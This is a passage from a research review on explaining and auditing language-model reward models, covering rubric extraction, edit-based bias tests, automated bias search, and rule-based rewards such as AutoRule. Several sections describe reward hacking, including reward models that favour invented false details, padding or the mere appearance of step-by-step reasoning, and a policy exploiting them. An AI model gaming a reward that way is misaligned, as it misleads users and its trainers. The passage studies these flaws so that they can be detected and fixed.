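Experts disagree with each other about as often. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons, each labelled by three experts. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and a trained rubric generator reached 65.68% accuracy on held-out pairs. The real ceiling for any model trained on these labels is higher than the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper bound. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, and two of the three presumably agreed on the rest, so always choosing the majority's answer would match about 86% of the individual labels.

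The closest parallel to ARGO's two figures comes from *CoVal*, by another OpenAI team. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank responses to value-sensitive prompts and to write and rate criteria for a good answer. They turned these criteria into a rubric for each prompt and tested the rubrics on new responses. The rubric scores matched an individual's choice a little over 60% of the time, but the order in the crowd's combined ranking 75% to 76% of the time. Both comparisons used the same rubrics and responses, so combining many people's judgements evidently made them easier to predict.

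This supports Sodhi and colleagues' explanation, but the "noise" includes real disagreement as well as careless mistakes, because Hitzig and colleagues chose prompts on which people hold different values. Averaging hides both, and a reward model may likewise hide the preferences of users in the minority.

The gap could also come from the scoring. Elsewhere, Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, which favours rubrics trained on that model's labels.

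If they instead scored the rubrics trained on user labels against the users' choices, the two percentages measure agreement with different things, and the rubrics could be equally good. Suppose the reward model picks the user's choice in 75 of 100 pairs, and a rubric agrees with the reward model 76% of the time, both when the reward model is right and when it is wrong. The rubric then matches the user in 57 of the 75 pairs where the reward model is right, and in the 6 of the other 25 where it disagrees with the reward model. The same rubric would therefore score 76% against the reward model and 63% against the users.

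The training labels also differed in form. The reward model supplied a probability for each pair, which carries more information than a choice and could have helped ARGO even if the users had made no mistakes. And the judge may resemble the reward model. If OpenAI trained both on similar preferences, they would tend to agree with each other more than either agrees with individual users.

Scoring both kinds of rubric, and the judge without a rubric, on both sets of labels would distinguish between most of these explanations. Sodhi and colleagues report two of those six scores.

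### The missing tests

At 76% agreement, the rubric leads to the wrong choice in about a quarter of the pairs, and Sodhi and colleagues give no account of these errors. Many could be minor errors, on pairs where the reward model had only a slight preference. But if the reward model gave one response a probability near 1 in many of these pairs, the rubric must be missing something important. Grouping the errors by the reward model's probability and by topic would help distinguish these cases. Grouping by topic would be especially useful because ARGO learns a single rubric for each domain, which Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge may be too coarse when preferences vary.

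They report no edit tests of the listed biases either, so the biases remain hypotheses about the reward model. For example, a confident tone might predict high rewards only because confident answers also tend to contain more code or examples.

The last missing experiment matters most for developers who want to use ARGO to fix a reward model. They could delete the rubric line that allows minor inaccuracies, train a chat model with a judge that follows the edited rubric, and check whether the chat model makes fewer errors. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits would improve behaviour, and call for experiments of this kind. Other researchers have trained models on extracted rules, but not on edited ARGO rubrics.

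As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, a detailed criticism or a direct follow-up. He et al. tested explanations of open reward models in September 2026 but did not discuss ARGO in their review of earlier methods. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on OpenAI's internal reward models, but they could run the same loop on an open one.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published a month after ARGO, describes a different kind of reward audit. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The team compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher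 when one of the words was present.

The comparison doesn't show whether the words themselves raised the reward, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Still, it revealed a pattern that ARGO could easily miss. If a word appears in one pair in a thousand, a criterion about it can change a rubric's agreement by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the search is unlikely to keep it. OpenAI found the goblin reward because users and employees had already noticed the mentions of goblins.

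## RewardExplainer and automated bias search, which test rules by editing responses

OpenAI could have tested its goblin finding more directly by deleting the word "goblin" from an answer and scoring it again. Several groups have built methods around such edit tests, although Sodhi and colleagues reported no edit tests for ARGO's lists of biases.

He and colleagues, who developed RewardExplainer, give an example that shows why the test is needed. A user's machine-learning model was 68% accurate and should be around 70% accurate after an update, with about 2 points of variation between runs. The user asks what performance to expect. The table shows a plain answer and six rewrites, each with a property that a reward model may favour for the wrong reasons.

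| Added property | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| None | "You can expect around 70% accuracy." | 6 |
| Padding | Adds a sentence that repeats the first one | 24 |
| Polished language | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." | 9 |
| Repeating the user's context | Begins with the earlier 68% and the update | 18 |
| Broader scope | Adds a remark about precision and recall | 23 |
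| Decisiveness | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." | 6 |
| A stated confidence level | Adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" | 20 |

None of the rewrites is clearly more useful, and the last is arguably worse because nothing in the question supports the figure of 80–90%.

Suppose a reward model simply favours longer answers, and it compares a plain answer with a longer one that states a confidence level. It will score the longer answer higher, so the rule "prefer answers that state a confidence level" predicts its choice correctly but is wrong about the cause. Padding the plain answer without mentioning confidence would expose the mistake, because the reward would still rise.

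The example also shows how hard it is to edit one property at a time. Five of the six rewrites are longer than the plain answer, so a higher reward for any of them could be due to length. (The paper does not give the rewards for these answers.)

### Contrastive explanations

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this test for language reward models. Bewley and Lecue, whose earlier decision trees did not need edit tests, helped to develop it. The method starts with two responses that a reward model has ranked. GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse in one respect, or the other response better, and the reward model scores the edited response. An edit that flips the ranking is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual. The researchers repeat this for 15 attributes,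 including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity.

The explanations can distinguish reward models that make the same choice for different reasons. In one example, two small reward models with the same architecture but different training data both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. One reversed its preference when GPT-4o made the response less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive, among other changes. The other reversed its preference for only two of the five edits that most reduced its reward, those to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this second model, which was trained on harmlessness data, had a more trustworthy basis for its preference. Checking only whether a rule list matches the models' choice on this pair would not reveal the difference between them.

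The edits also revealed undesirable preferences. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, the second model gave a cautious response a higher reward after GPT-4o added disrespectful language or incorrect information. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, also gave higher rewards to some disrespectful edits.

Flips are a crude measure because they depend on how far apart the two responses' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 points reverses the preference if the scores were 0.3 points apart, but not if they were 2 points apart. Long responses are also harder to flip. Jiang and colleagues found edits that reversed the preference from both sides in 80% of pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where most responses are a few sentences long, but in only 33% of pairs from HelpSteer2, where responses are about 800 words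 long.

### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Language models tend to change more than they are asked to when editing text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows this problem with a property that should not affect the reward, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel.

One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and has a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see some of my favorite stars") and also corrects the typos without being asked. The reward rises to −5.6. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

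Reber and colleagues then have GPT-4o edit the first rewrite so that it starts with a vowel again. The new version ("It was great to see...") also scores −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the difference between their scores is zero, which is correct.

For a response $y$, let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite that has the property and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated effect on the reward $R$ is

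$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the property} \\ R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks it} \end{cases}$$

RATE averages $\delta$ over a dataset. The formula excludes the original response's reward, so any general polish the rewriter adds appears on both sides and cancels.

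To check this, Reber and colleagues added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, RATE also found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

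The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add to the reward separately from the property. The answer with a confidence level breaks the first assumption. Adding the confidence level lengthens the answer by 14 words and removing it shortens the answer by 14, so the two rewrites still differ in length and the estimate includes any effect of length. To prevent this, the rewriter would have to offset the 14 words elsewhere in the answer.

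### Searching for biases that nobody has named

Contrastive explanations and RATE test properties that researchers chose in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to propose the properties in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They count a property as a bias if adding it to responses raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the edited response less than half the time.

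The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for political opinions. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads the answers and scores, then proposes properties that might explain the differences in score. To steer it towards flaws, Wang and colleagues reverse the scores they give it, so that the highest-reward answers look like the worst.

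The search then edits responses to add each property and measures how this changes the reward and the judge's assessment. It keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a poor assessment. A language model writes variations on these, and the process repeats.

The strangest result came from a typo in one of the sampled answers. It led to this sequence of candidates:

| Round | Property | Average change in reward | Judge chooses the edited response |
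|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea was that typos raise the reward, but they lowered it. Two rounds of variations on that idea led to a real bias. The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, preferred triple spaces in many, but not all, topics that called for conversational text.

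Another candidate came from questions about events that never happened. The reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias, so they tested the effect of including specific false details about the event, a property they had written themselves. These details raised the average reward by 2.52, but the judge chose the edited answer only 15.6% of the time. This is a serious fault because a policy could raise its reward by inventing facts.

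They also measured biases that earlier research had found in other reward models. Adding bold text raised the average reward by 0.39 on a broad mix of prompts and by 1.04 on requests for how-to guides. Adding a list barely changed the average reward on the broad mix (+0.02) but raised it by 2.30 on the how-to requests. A rule about lists would therefore need to specify the kind of prompt.

### How often the search is wrong

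Seventeen candidates passed all the earlier filters and reached the final test on new prompts, where ten passed. Four failed because the reward model showed no significant preference for the property, and three because the judge showed no significant preference against it. This failure rate of about 41% could overstate the false-positive rate, since the statistical threshold was strict and a weak but real bias could miss it.

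Some of the ten are arguably not biases. One was suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress, and another was adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour. Claude preferred responses without these additions, but many people would not, so the list partly reflects disagreements between Claude and the reward model.

It is harder to know how many biases the search missed. Wang and colleagues planted artificial preferences for openings such as "Sure", for section headings and for lists, then checked whether the first step proposed them. That step did best when some of the sampled answers had the property and others lacked it. These estimates are rough because each setting had only ten runs. The final candidates came from just 7 of the 20 topics, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some biases. They also studied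 only Skywork reward models, whereas *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured several types of bias in five models.

Three language models from different companies made the edits in the final test. For 16 of the 17 properties, the rewritten response had the intended property more than 90% of the time. However, when two of the rewriters made the same edit to the same response, the correlation between the resulting changes in reward was only about 0.5. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation, so a test on a single response is less reliable.

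### How RewardExplainer learns from edit tests

Wang and colleagues look for biases that recur across many conversations. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, explains why a reward model prefers one particular response to another. Each explanation, which they call a mechanism, is a short rule such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process".

The explainer's training began with GPT-4o writing rules for 4,825 pairs, which smaller language models were fine-tuned to imitate. The fine-tuned model then proposed several rules for each of 4,000 pairs. For each rule, another language model added the property to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one.

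For each pair, He and colleagues used the rules that passed both edits as preferred outputs and an equal number of rules that had not passed both as rejected outputs. They trained the explainer on these with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones. After training, the explainer can propose rules for a new pair without any edits.

The table shows the results for FsfairX, one of three reward models in the study. The explainer was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

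| Source of the rules | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both | Matched the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Explainer before edit feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Explainer after edit feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Training on edit results clearly helped. The improvement was smaller for RM-Mistral-7B, where the same explainer rose from 38.0% to 42.9% on both edits.

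In one published example, a user asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. One response works through the problem in steps and gets 24, and the other just gives 4. Both are wrong, but RM-Mistral-7B scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the first lowered its score by 3.6 points, to below that of the second. The reward model was rewarding the appearance of step-by-step reasoning, which a policy could learn to produce without getting the algebra right.

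### Why 91.6% and 48.4% are compatible

The explainer already knows which response won, so the 91.6% is not a success rate for predicting the reward model's choices. The prompt in the paper's appendix labels the preferred response as the target, and the explainer has to say why the reward model chose it. A judge then reads one rule and the two responses, in random order, and decides which response fits the rule better. The rule counts as correct if the judge picks the response with the higher reward.

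Any rule that describes a true difference between the responses would pass. If the winner is the answer with the confidence level, the rule "mentions a range of percentages" passes whether or not percentages affect the reward model's score. The 91.6% therefore measures how well the rules distinguish the winner from the loser. It is not comparable with ARGO's 76%, which came from applying a rubric to pairs that were not used to write it.

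The edit test is harder, and imperfect rewriting could account for some of the failures. From the published rates, the outcomes break down as follows:

| Outcome | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Passed both edits | 48% |
| Passed only when adding | 17% |
| Passed only when removing | 10% |
| Passed neither | 25% |

He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original, so their method does not cancel the side effects of rewriting as RATE does. A rewriter that tidies every response would raise the reward whether it was adding or removing a feature. This would make tests that add the feature easier to pass and tests that remove it harder. The gap between 17% and 10% fits that pattern, but it is too small to explain most of the failures.

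Random variation may matter more. He and colleagues use one edit in each direction, and Wang and colleagues' correlation of about 0.5 suggests that a different rewriter would often get a different result. Some of these results would differ only in the size of the change, which would not affect whether a rule passes.

Language-model judges gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 on a sample of 50 pairs, but the published examples suggest that these judges miss changes that matter to the reward. One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the rule is to answer directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled about whether cattle have wings. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose by 2.7 points, but the new sentence also supplied a clear, correct answer that had been missing. The edit in the other direction mostly moved the correct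 answer from the start to the end, and the reward fell by 1.3 points, which is probably closer to the effect of directness.

So poor edits can help a rule pass as well as cause it to fail. A rule can also pass by chance, because any change in the predicted direction counts, however small. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a worthless rule will pass both tests a quarter of the time. If all the genuine rules and a quarter of the worthless ones pass, a pass rate of 48.4% would mean that only about 31% of the rules are genuine.

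That calculation is only illustrative, because the real pass rate for worthless rules is unknown. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the total number of rules the explainer wrote (three for each of 300 pairs), so rules that the rewriter could not turn into an edit probably counted as failures. This would lower the pass rate. He and colleagues also made random edits, but they report only the quality of the writing, not the effect on the reward. Measuring that effect, and repeating the main test with RATE's double rewrites, would show how much of the gap comes from the editing.

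### What a passed test establishes

The same rule could also pass one test and fail another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine explanations that identify the most important parts of an input. One common criterion is whether keeping only those parts preserves the model's output. Another is whether deleting them changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

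Edit tests could disagree in a similar way. Suppose an answer contains two confident phrases, and either one is enough to earn the full reward for confidence. Deleting one doesn't change the reward, so the rule fails the removal test. But adding the same phrase to an answer with no confident phrases would raise the reward, so the rule would pass an addition test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ in which comparisons they make, what they count as a favourable result and how they combine the results. They restrict their analysis to explanations that score or select input features, but suggest that it may extend to counterfactual ones. The methods in this section differ in all three respects:

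| Method | Comparison | Favourable result | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | One edit per attribute | The preference flips | Share of pairs |
| RATE | Two rewrites of each response | None, since it measures the size of the effect | Average |
| Wang and colleagues | Edits by three rewriters across many prompts | The reward rises and the judge objects | Averages and significance tests |
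| RewardExplainer | One addition and one removal in a single pair | Any change in the predicted direction | Both must pass |

A rule can pass in RewardExplainer even if neither edit would flip the preference. For example, two responses' rewards might differ by 1 point, while adding a property to the worse response raises its reward by only 0.2 and removing it from the better one lowers its reward by only 0.1. Wang and colleagues' search would reject the same property if it lowers the reward in most other conversations.

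A pass in RewardExplainer therefore shows only that two particular edits to one pair moved the reward in the expected directions, not that the property was the main reason for the preference. In another published pair, the user asks how many legs a MacBook has. The winning response says it has none, and the losing one says it has four. All three of the explainer's rules passed, including one about describing the object's physical structure, but none mentions that the winning answer was correct.

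Shanklin and colleagues think the right criterion depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know what a policy will exploit needs the average effect, over many prompts, of edits the policy could plausibly make itself. Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this than RewardExplainer does, though they warn that a policy may never produce some of the oddities they found, such as triple spaces.

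RewardExplainer can also produce a list of rules for a whole reward model. He and colleagues grouped the rules from 100 pairs and had a language model merge and filter them into 15 general ones. They don't describe testing the merged rules by editing responses, so the evidence for the individual rules may not apply to the merged ones.

### Using the rules to repair a reward model

He and colleagues also used their rules to make reward models less biased. For each reward model, they took 50 pairs and kept the rules that had passed both edits in cases where the reward model disagreed with the human label. For RM-Mistral-7B, grouping these rules produced the six properties in the accuracy example.

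They then added one of these properties to the rejected response in existing preference pairs, and kept the pairs in which GPT-4o still judged the chosen response better. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse response because of, for example, padding. They trained on an equal mix of new and ordinary pairs, and compared the result with training on the same number of ordinary pairs alone.

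| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | Half targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

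The targeted pairs helped every time, but on RewardHackBench the ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of each improvement. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork, which barely changed. They also prevented a side effect in RM-Mistral-7B, whose score on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions fell from 77.6 to 72.4 with ordinary pairs alone but rose to 78.6 with the mixture. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than 2 points.

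These results show that the rules are useful for producing training data. They are weaker evidence that the edit test picked the right rules, because adding any superficial property to rejected answers might make a reward model more robust. He and colleagues could check this by building a second training set from rules that failed the test.

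## Compositional preference models and AutoRule, which train on written criteria

He and colleagues used their rules to correct existing reward models. Developers can also make rules part of the reward by having a language model score each response against them and training a policy on the scores. A rule list used this way doesn't have to match another reward model, so fidelity is no longer the main concern. Mistakes in the list, or in how the language model applies it, directly affect the policy's training.

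### Thirteen features and a logistic regression

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this idea in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, published at ICLR 2024. They chose 13 features of a response, some desirable, such as relevance and factuality, and others undesirable, such as repetition and bias. They also used the length of the response.

A language model scores each response on one feature at a time. The method rescales the scores so that each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a logistic regression finds the weights $\lambda$ that best predict the annotators' choices:

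$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_c \lambda_c (a_c-b_c)}}$$

Here $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two responses' scores on feature $c$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward written out as a weighted sum.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is long and repetitive and gives the wrong time, while response B is short and correct. With three features and invented weights, the rewards are:

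| Feature | Weight | A's score | Adds to A | B's score | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Factuality | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Repetitiveness | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Reward | | | −0.20 | | 0.70 |

The difference is 0.9, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or 71%.

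The weights also show how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another, which ARGO's final rubrics do not. Here, 1.6 standard deviations of extra detail raise the reward as much as one standard deviation of factuality. If A were only as repetitive as B and had one standard deviation more detail, its reward would rise to 0.90, above B's, although an egg cooked as A describes would still come out wrong.

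### Tests of robustness and quality

Go and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from SHP, a dataset of answers to questions posted online. They built two compositional models, one with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and one with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model from Flan-T5-XL.

They first tested whether a model's scores depend on which pairs happen to be in its training data. They trained each kind of model twice, on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. A small language model then wrote up to 256 responses to each prompt, and they picked the one that the first copy scored highest. If the second copy scores that response much lower, the first copy's high score is probably due to the particular pairs it was trained on. The gap between the two scores was much smaller for the compositional models, which became consistent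 with as few as 500 training pairs.

The second test measured over-optimisation, which occurs when selecting more strongly for a learned reward stops improving the true one. Go and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and labelled the training pairs with it. They trained each kind of model on these labels and again selected the response it scored highest from a growing number of candidates. The learned and true scores diverged in every case, but the gap was smaller for the compositional models and appeared later.

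In the test of response quality, each preference model picked the best of 16 responses. Claude 2 then compared that pick with a random response from the same 16.

| Model that picked the response | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model | 58.8% | 56.4% |

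The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both use Flan-T5-XL. The compositional model did clearly better on HH-RLHF, but its lead of 1.6 points on SHP is well within the standard errors of about 4 points. The higher figures for GPT-3.5 come from a single trial and partly reflect a stronger language model.

### Are so few parameters hard to exploit?

Go and colleagues attribute the robustness to the small number of trained weights, 14 in the first test, and to their choice of features that should matter. A regression with 14 weights can't learn to score responses higher for containing a particular phrase, the way a network with 3 billion weights can.

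This explains the first test's result, but it also suggests the result may be weak evidence. Two regressions on the same feature scores can differ only slightly, and they would agree just as closely if the scores were wrong in the same way. The second test is better evidence because the true reward did not come from the features.

A policy could also exploit the language model that supplies the scores, rather than the 14 weights. In one published example, a response to a question about the history of the Mona Lisa claimed that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave this false answer a factuality score of 0.28, slightly above the average for the training data, and rated it as detailed as the correct answer. This suggests that a policy that learned to confidently invent history would lose little reward.

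The experiments test this weakness only to a limited extent. Picking the best of 256 responses can expose a scoring mistake only if the small model already writes responses that trigger it. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so responses that first trigger a mistake by chance can become common.

The feature names also need checking, because a scale may run in the opposite direction to its name. This is probably true of "fail-to-consider-context", which has the largest weight, +0.420, in the Flan-T5-XL version. Read literally, that weight would mean annotators preferred responses that ignored the context, but in examples from the GPT-3.5 version, the better responses score higher on this feature.

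### AutoRule

Go and colleagues wrote their features by hand. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extracted rules from preference data and used them in reinforcement learning. Their method has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads two responses and the label, and explains why the winner might have been preferred.
2. R1 extracts rules from the reasoning it wrote before its final explanation.
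3. R1 merges duplicates and near-duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the rules.

From 256 pairs in UltraFeedback, this produced 25 rules, such as "Validate answers against provided context and avoid unsupported extrapolation."

The reasons behind these rules come from R1, not the annotators. R1 is told which response won and has to produce an explanation. In one published example, about what zoos do for conservation, the losing response begins with "Did you know". R1's reasoning first describes this opening as potentially engaging, then as possibly too informal, and the final explanation lists it as a fault. The label doesn't show whether the opening affected the choice. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model, so R1 is explaining another model's choices.

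Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, AutoRule does not use the labels to filter its rules. Wang and Xiong later checked the rules against the labels on 1,024 test pairs. Where a rule favoured one response, it matched the label 66.6% to 85.5% of the time, depending on the rule. They do not report how often each rule favoured either response.

During training, a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, acts as the verifier. It answers yes or no for each rule, and the share of rules a response satisfies, $s$, goes into the total reward:

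$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{learned}} + (10s - 7.5) - \text{penalty for drifting from the original model}$$

With 25 rules, each is worth 0.4 points. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses to the same prompt. Wang and Xiong sampled two per prompt and divided the rewards by their spread, so only the order of the two totals matters. If the learned reward model puts the first response ahead by 1 point, the second can overtake it by satisfying three more rules than the first, which are worth 1.2 points. If both satisfy the same number, the learned reward alone determines which has the higher total.

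### Where AutoRule's gains come from

Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with the rules and compared it with versions trained on the same learned reward without them. The first two columns of results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled figure adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer answers. The last column compares each model with Llama-3-8B before reinforcement learning.

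| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.1% | 16.1% | 75.9% |
| GRPO, settings tuned to limit length | 16.8% | 16.8% | 75.9% |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 16.2% | 12.5% | 76.1% |
| AutoRule | 21.6% | 18.6% | 77.2% |
| AutoRule, rules from R1's final explanations | 19.7% | 16.5% | 75.9% |
| AutoRule without the conciseness condition | 16.5% | 21.6% | 74.6% |
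| AutoRule without conciseness or scaling | 14.5% | 17.8% | 75.7% |

(The paper's text describes the last two variants differently from its table, but its list of training runs supports the table.)

The headline gain of 28.6% is relative, reflecting a rise from 16.8% to 21.6%, or 4.8 percentage points. On UltraFeedback, the gain over the best alternative is only about one point. Wang and Xiong also extracted 20 rules from half of MT-Bench's 80 questions and tested on the other half. The average second-turn score was 7.83 out of 10, compared with 7.38 for plain GRPO, but the first-turn score was slightly lower, at 7.88 compared with 7.98.

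The researchers added the conciseness condition. The verifier answers yes only if a response satisfies the rule *and* is concise. Under its instructions, a rule that doesn't apply, such as one about translations, counts as satisfied, but the response still has to be concise. A long-winded answer can therefore fail all 25 rules at once, which makes conciseness worth up to 10 points, compared with 0.4 for each rule's own requirement.

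Without this condition, AutoRule's length-controlled win rate falls to 16.5%, just below the best model trained without rules. Its raw win rate rises to 21.6%, the highest in the table. The extracted rules seem to produce answers that the judge picks more often, but these answers are probably longer, and the advantage disappears when the win rate is corrected for length.

Most of the main result therefore depends on a criterion that people wrote. The preference data supported this criterion relatively weakly, since the two extracted rules about brevity had the lowest agreement with the labels, at 66.6% and 67.4%. Using the verifier to check only whether each response is concise, with the same scaling, would show how much the other criteria contribute. The length penalty in the table partly substitutes for this test, but it counts words and does not distinguish a necessarily long answer from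 a padded one.

### The test for reward hacking

Wang and Xiong tested for reward hacking by training for two passes over the data and evaluating the models on 128 examples during training. The UltraFeedback win rates of plain GRPO and GRPO with a length penalty began to fall after step 52. AutoRule's stayed high, as did that of GRPO with the tuned settings. AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of all the GRPO versions on AlpacaEval 2.0.

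The tuned version had a lower learning rate than plain GRPO and a penalty for drifting that was five times as strong. AutoRule stayed stable with plain GRPO's settings, so more cautious training cannot explain its result. However, its 5-point lead is uncertain, because a win rate of around 20% on 128 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Wang and Xiong argue that yes-or-no questions are harder to exploit than a continuous score because the verifier makes fewer subtle distinctions. But when they asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, its more common answer made up only 83.6% of its replies on average. They turned random sampling off in training. A policy could also learn phrases that make the verifier answer yes, and a test that tracks only win rates might not reveal this.

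### Setting the weights when there are many rules

AutoRule gives all its rules the same weight, although some are much better predictors than others. Go and colleagues fitted their weights to labels. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets each rule's weight according to how widely its ratings vary, without fitting anything.

Llama3-70B-Instruct rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, Li and colleagues calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Ratings on rules with higher entropy less often favoured the response that annotators had chosen. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, though each figure is based on only ten rules.

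ENCORE turns the entropy $H_k$ of each rule into a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses the same rating and the other 10% a lower one, so its entropy is 0.33. A second rule spreads its ratings evenly over five levels, so its entropy is 1.61. If these were the only rules, the first would get 66% of the weight and the second 34%.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model to predict all ten ratings and compared ways of combining them. On the safety questions in RewardBench, ENCORE's weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights chosen by a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the scores were 83.1% and 77.7%.

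The method takes little compute and worked in these tests, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. High-entropy ratings can resemble random guessing, as Li and colleagues suggest, but a rule that gave every chosen response a 5 and every rejected response a 1 would have an entropy of 0.69, and ENCORE would give this perfect rule less weight than the nearly constant one above. Their theorem does not settle this, because it assumes that a high-entropy rule fails to rate better responses higher, which is the point in question. The correlation may hold for safety rules because most responses are safe and a good rule rarely flags one. Developers should check it on their own rules before relying on it.

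### A reward built from Claude's constitution

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) uses entropy in the opposite way, discarding criteria whose ratings vary too little to distinguish between responses. The researchers started with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which Claude Opus 4.7 divided into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and a quotation from the constitution. They kept the 89 whose ratings varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust.

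They split criteria that combined several behaviours so that they could change one behaviour at a time. For example, they split "political balance" into one criterion for how well a response argues the liberal side and another for how well it argues the conservative side.

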